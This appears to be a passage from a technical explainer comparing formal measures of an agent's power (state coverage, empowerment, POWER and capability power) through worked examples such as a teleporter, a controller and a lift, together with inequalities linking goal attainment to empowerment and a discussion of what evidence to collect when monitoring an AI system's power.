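Capability power can be well above this lower bound. In the eight-floor lift that obeys half the time, the passenger reaches the intended floor with probability 9/16. Capability power is then 1.34 bits with $\zeta = 2$, while empowerment is only 0.78 bits. Although both measures use bits, the difference between them has no simple meaning.

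### A teleporter and a controller

Two simple worlds show how far coverage can differ from all three measures. In both, the agent starts outside the cells, presses a button once and stays where it lands. In the teleporter world, every button sends the agent to one of 100 cells at random. In the controller world, the agent can choose any of 10 cells. The controller world's entropy is calculated for an agent that chooses all ten equally often.

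| Measure | Teleporter | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the final cell (bits) | 6.64 | 3.32 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0 | 3.32 |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Capability power, $\zeta = 2$ (bits) | −6.64 | 3.32 |

Coverage alone ranks the teleporter first. Its 100 cells contribute $\log_2 100$ bits of entropy, but the buttons don't affect the outcome, so its empowerment is zero. A random cell has an average reward of 0.5. Each cell has an attainment probability of 0.01, so the sum of squares is $100 \times 0.0001 = 0.01$, whose base-2 logarithm is −6.64.

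Enlarging the teleporter makes the measures diverge further. With a million cells, its entropy is 19.9 bits, its POWER is still 0.5 and its capability power is −19.9 bits. A controller with two cells scores higher on every measure except coverage.

Some figures in the table are negative because the starting state doesn't belong to any goal. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, so the current state always counts as one attained goal and power can't fall below zero. The table drops this requirement, as they do when they compare their measure with empowerment. If the starting state were also a goal, capability power would be 0.01 bits for the teleporter and 3.46 bits for the controller, and the ranking would not change.

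The POWER figures depend on the reward distribution. Suppose the controller's ten cells are among the teleporter's 100, and one cell has a reward of 1 while the rest have 0. If that cell is equally likely to be any of the 100, POWER is 0.10 for the controller and 0.01 for the teleporter. If it is known to be one of the 90 cells that the controller can't reach, the controller's POWER is 0 and the teleporter's is still 0.01. In the first case, the teleporter does better for 90 of the 100 possible reward positions, but the controller has the higher average because its advantage in the other ten is much larger.

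### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect capability power with empowerment through a chain of inequalities. They consider a person who has one of $N$ equally likely goals and keeps it for a fixed number of steps. Goal revelation is the mutual information $I(G;\xi)$ between the goal $G$ and the resulting trajectory $\xi$, which measures how much an observer learns about the goal by watching what happens. It equals the information from a label when the label is the person's goal.

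They prove the first three inequalities below. The last one follows because trajectory entropy is the sum of directed information and the uncertainty that the environment adds:

$$F \le I(G;\xi) \le I(A\to\xi) \le \mathfrak{E} \le \max H(\xi).$$

Here $\mathfrak{E}$ is the whole-path version of empowerment.

The floor $F$ comes from attainment. An observer can guess that the person was pursuing whichever goal came about. If no trajectory satisfies two goals, this guess is right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the accuracy of a guess to the uncertainty that remains, turns the success rate into bits. If the average attainment probability $c$ is at least $1/N$, then with $\zeta = 1$ and no discount

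$$F = \log_2 N - B(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $B(c)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $c$. When every goal is certain to succeed, $F$ is $\log_2 N$, the most that anyone could learn about the goal.

Goal revelation can't exceed directed information because the goal affects the trajectory only through the person's actions. Directed information can't exceed empowerment because empowerment takes the maximum over all ways of acting, including the person's own.

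Suppose a passenger picks a target floor at random and presses its button in the lift that responds to its buttons half the time. The lower bound $F$, goal revelation, directed information and empowerment all equal 0.78 bits, while the entropy of the destination is 3 bits. On the teleporter, the same four quantities are zero and the entropy is 6.64 bits. Coverage is at the opposite end of the chain from attainment, so any amount of coverage is possible when the attainment probability is low.

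### Where the chain breaks

The inequalities run in one direction only, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with two constructions.

In the first, a person has four goals, each of which is to enter a particular room, and there is also a board with seven switches. An assistant robot can either block the rooms and let the switches work, or open the rooms and freeze the switches. With working switches, the person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which gives $8^3$ trajectories and 9 bits of empowerment. With open rooms, they can enter one of the four rooms at one of the three steps or never enter any, which gives 13 trajectories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore block the rooms, and the person could attain none of their goals. Adding switches or steps increases the gap without limit.

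Measuring power by coverage leads to the same mistake. After three steps the switches can be in 64 positions, so the maximum final-state entropy is 6 bits. The open rooms allow only five final positions, so their maximum is 2.32 bits. The error comes from counting differences that no goal depends on, not from noise, since both worlds are deterministic.

The second construction rewires an interface so that each goal's actions produce the result of another goal. An observer who knows the wiring can still identify the goal from the trajectory, so goal revelation stays the same, but the person never gets what they want. In the worked example, which has two goals, the swap lowers both attainment probabilities from 0.9 to 0 and $F$ from 0.53 bits to 0, while goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. The agent that always goes to the state opposite the labelled one has the same problem.

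The rewired person has lost knowledge but not options, since they could learn the new wiring. Empowerment stays the same, and so does POWER, which assumes the best policy. Capability power changes because Heitzig and Potham compute it from a model of how the person actually behaves. The right measure depends on whether one wants to know what the person can do today or what they could learn to do.

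### How often the measures agree

The constructions are extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. Every state had eight actions and five outcomes, with random probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce it. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor $F$ 0.274. The inequalities are guaranteed to hold, and they did in all 50,000 states.

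The three measures ranked states only moderately alike. Within an environment, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation, and 0.58 between empowerment and $F$. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same highest-scoring state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and $F$ did in 41.8%. But the state with the highest $F$ ranked, on average, at the 96th percentile for goal revelation. In further runs, agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew.

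These conditions favour agreement, because the environments have no useless switches and no swapped wiring. They are much less favourable to coverage, which the simulations leave out. With outcome probabilities drawn this way, a single action has an average outcome entropy of 1.85 bits, so an agent that always took the same action would show more than three times as much entropy as the average empowerment in these states.

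### Evidence to collect alongside coverage

A record of the states an AI system visits can overstate or understate its power. Three further kinds of evidence help, each more demanding than the last.

The easiest evidence to add to a coverage measurement is a record of the agent's actions, which lets an analyst estimate how much of the variation in states the actions explain. If the agent's choices don't depend on anything missing from the record, the information that the actions carry about the states is a lower bound on empowerment. If the choices do depend on something missing, as with the agent that reads a weather vane, the estimate can be too high.

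Interventions, in which an experimenter sets the actions by hand, deal with that problem. They measure what the action channel can do, regardless of who uses it. However, they provide little evidence of whether the agent has learned to use it, and testing long action sequences takes many trials.

Goal-reaching tests, which give the agent random goals with deadlines, measure that knowledge. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues provide a formula for turning the results into bits, which also works when goals overlap. Let $p$ be the rate at which the agent satisfies its assigned goal, and let $q$ be the rate at which the same trajectories satisfy a goal drawn at random. Then

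$$I(G;\xi) \ge p\log_2\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the goals are 100 cells and the agent always ends in exactly one of them, so $q = 0.01$. An agent that reaches its assigned cell in 90% of tests has at least 5.51 bits of goal revelation, and therefore at least that much empowerment over the length of the test. An agent on the teleporter succeeds 1% of the time, which gives 0 bits. Both agents could have 6.64 bits of coverage.

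The formula also gives a small positive number for an agent that succeeds less often than chance, so the tester has to check that $p$ is above $q$. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose it for monitoring how much power people keep when they use an AI system, and they warn against training a system on the score, since that would corrupt the measurement. The score also depends on which goals are listed, so an agent that fails at all of them may still be very good at something that nobody thought to include.

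An agent can do poorly because of ignorance that it will later overcome. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the agent first goes left or right. On the left, it can easily find two outcomes. On the right, there are three, but two of them each require one particular action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With independent uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random gets 0.5 on average. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy outcomes gets 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five gets 0.83. Standard POWER is 0.83 because it assumes the best policy. By that standard, anyone who buys a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers wins. Turner and colleagues therefore also define a version of POWER for the policies that the agent can actually find.

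Standard POWER and empowerment measure the most an agent could do in its environment, while a test gives a lower bound on what the agent can do now. An autonomous explorer returns a list of $L$-controllable states with a policy for reaching each one, so its output comes close to a complete set of such tests.

### Coverage as a first signal

Coverage is still much easier to compute than exact empowerment. It requires only a list of visited states, while exact empowerment requires the transition probabilities and a search over action sequences. With five actions and ten steps, there are already nearly ten million sequences.

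Researchers have used this shortcut before. Du and colleagues (2020) built an assistant to increase a person's empowerment. Heitzig and Potham note that empowerment is hard to compute, and that Du and colleagues replaced it with the variance of the final states reached under a random policy. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Franzmeyer and colleagues (2022) also used the diversity of reachable states as a stand-in for another agent's choice.

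Running a random policy is better than watching the agent's own behaviour, because it tries options that the agent leaves unused. But it still counts variation that is due to chance, and it can miss outcomes that take a long, precise sequence of actions. Variance adds a further distortion, because it measures how far apart the outcomes are instead of how many there are. If the teleporter's 100 cells form a ten-by-ten grid, the variances of the two coordinates add up to 16.5. A controller that can reach ten cells in a row scores 8.25, and one that can reach only two cells, in opposite corners, scores 40.5.

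Coverage works best for comparing similar situations. If every sequence of actions leaves the same uncertainty $h$ about the final state, empowerment equals the greatest final-state entropy minus $h$. Comparing the greatest entropies then ranks situations correctly, even if $h is unknown. So if a random policy can reach many more states after a change, such as engineers giving the system a new tool, that is a good reason to look more closely. Repeating the same actions from the same starting state is a quick way to check whether chance affects the outcome. On the teleporter, two presses of the same button lead to different cells 99 times in 100.
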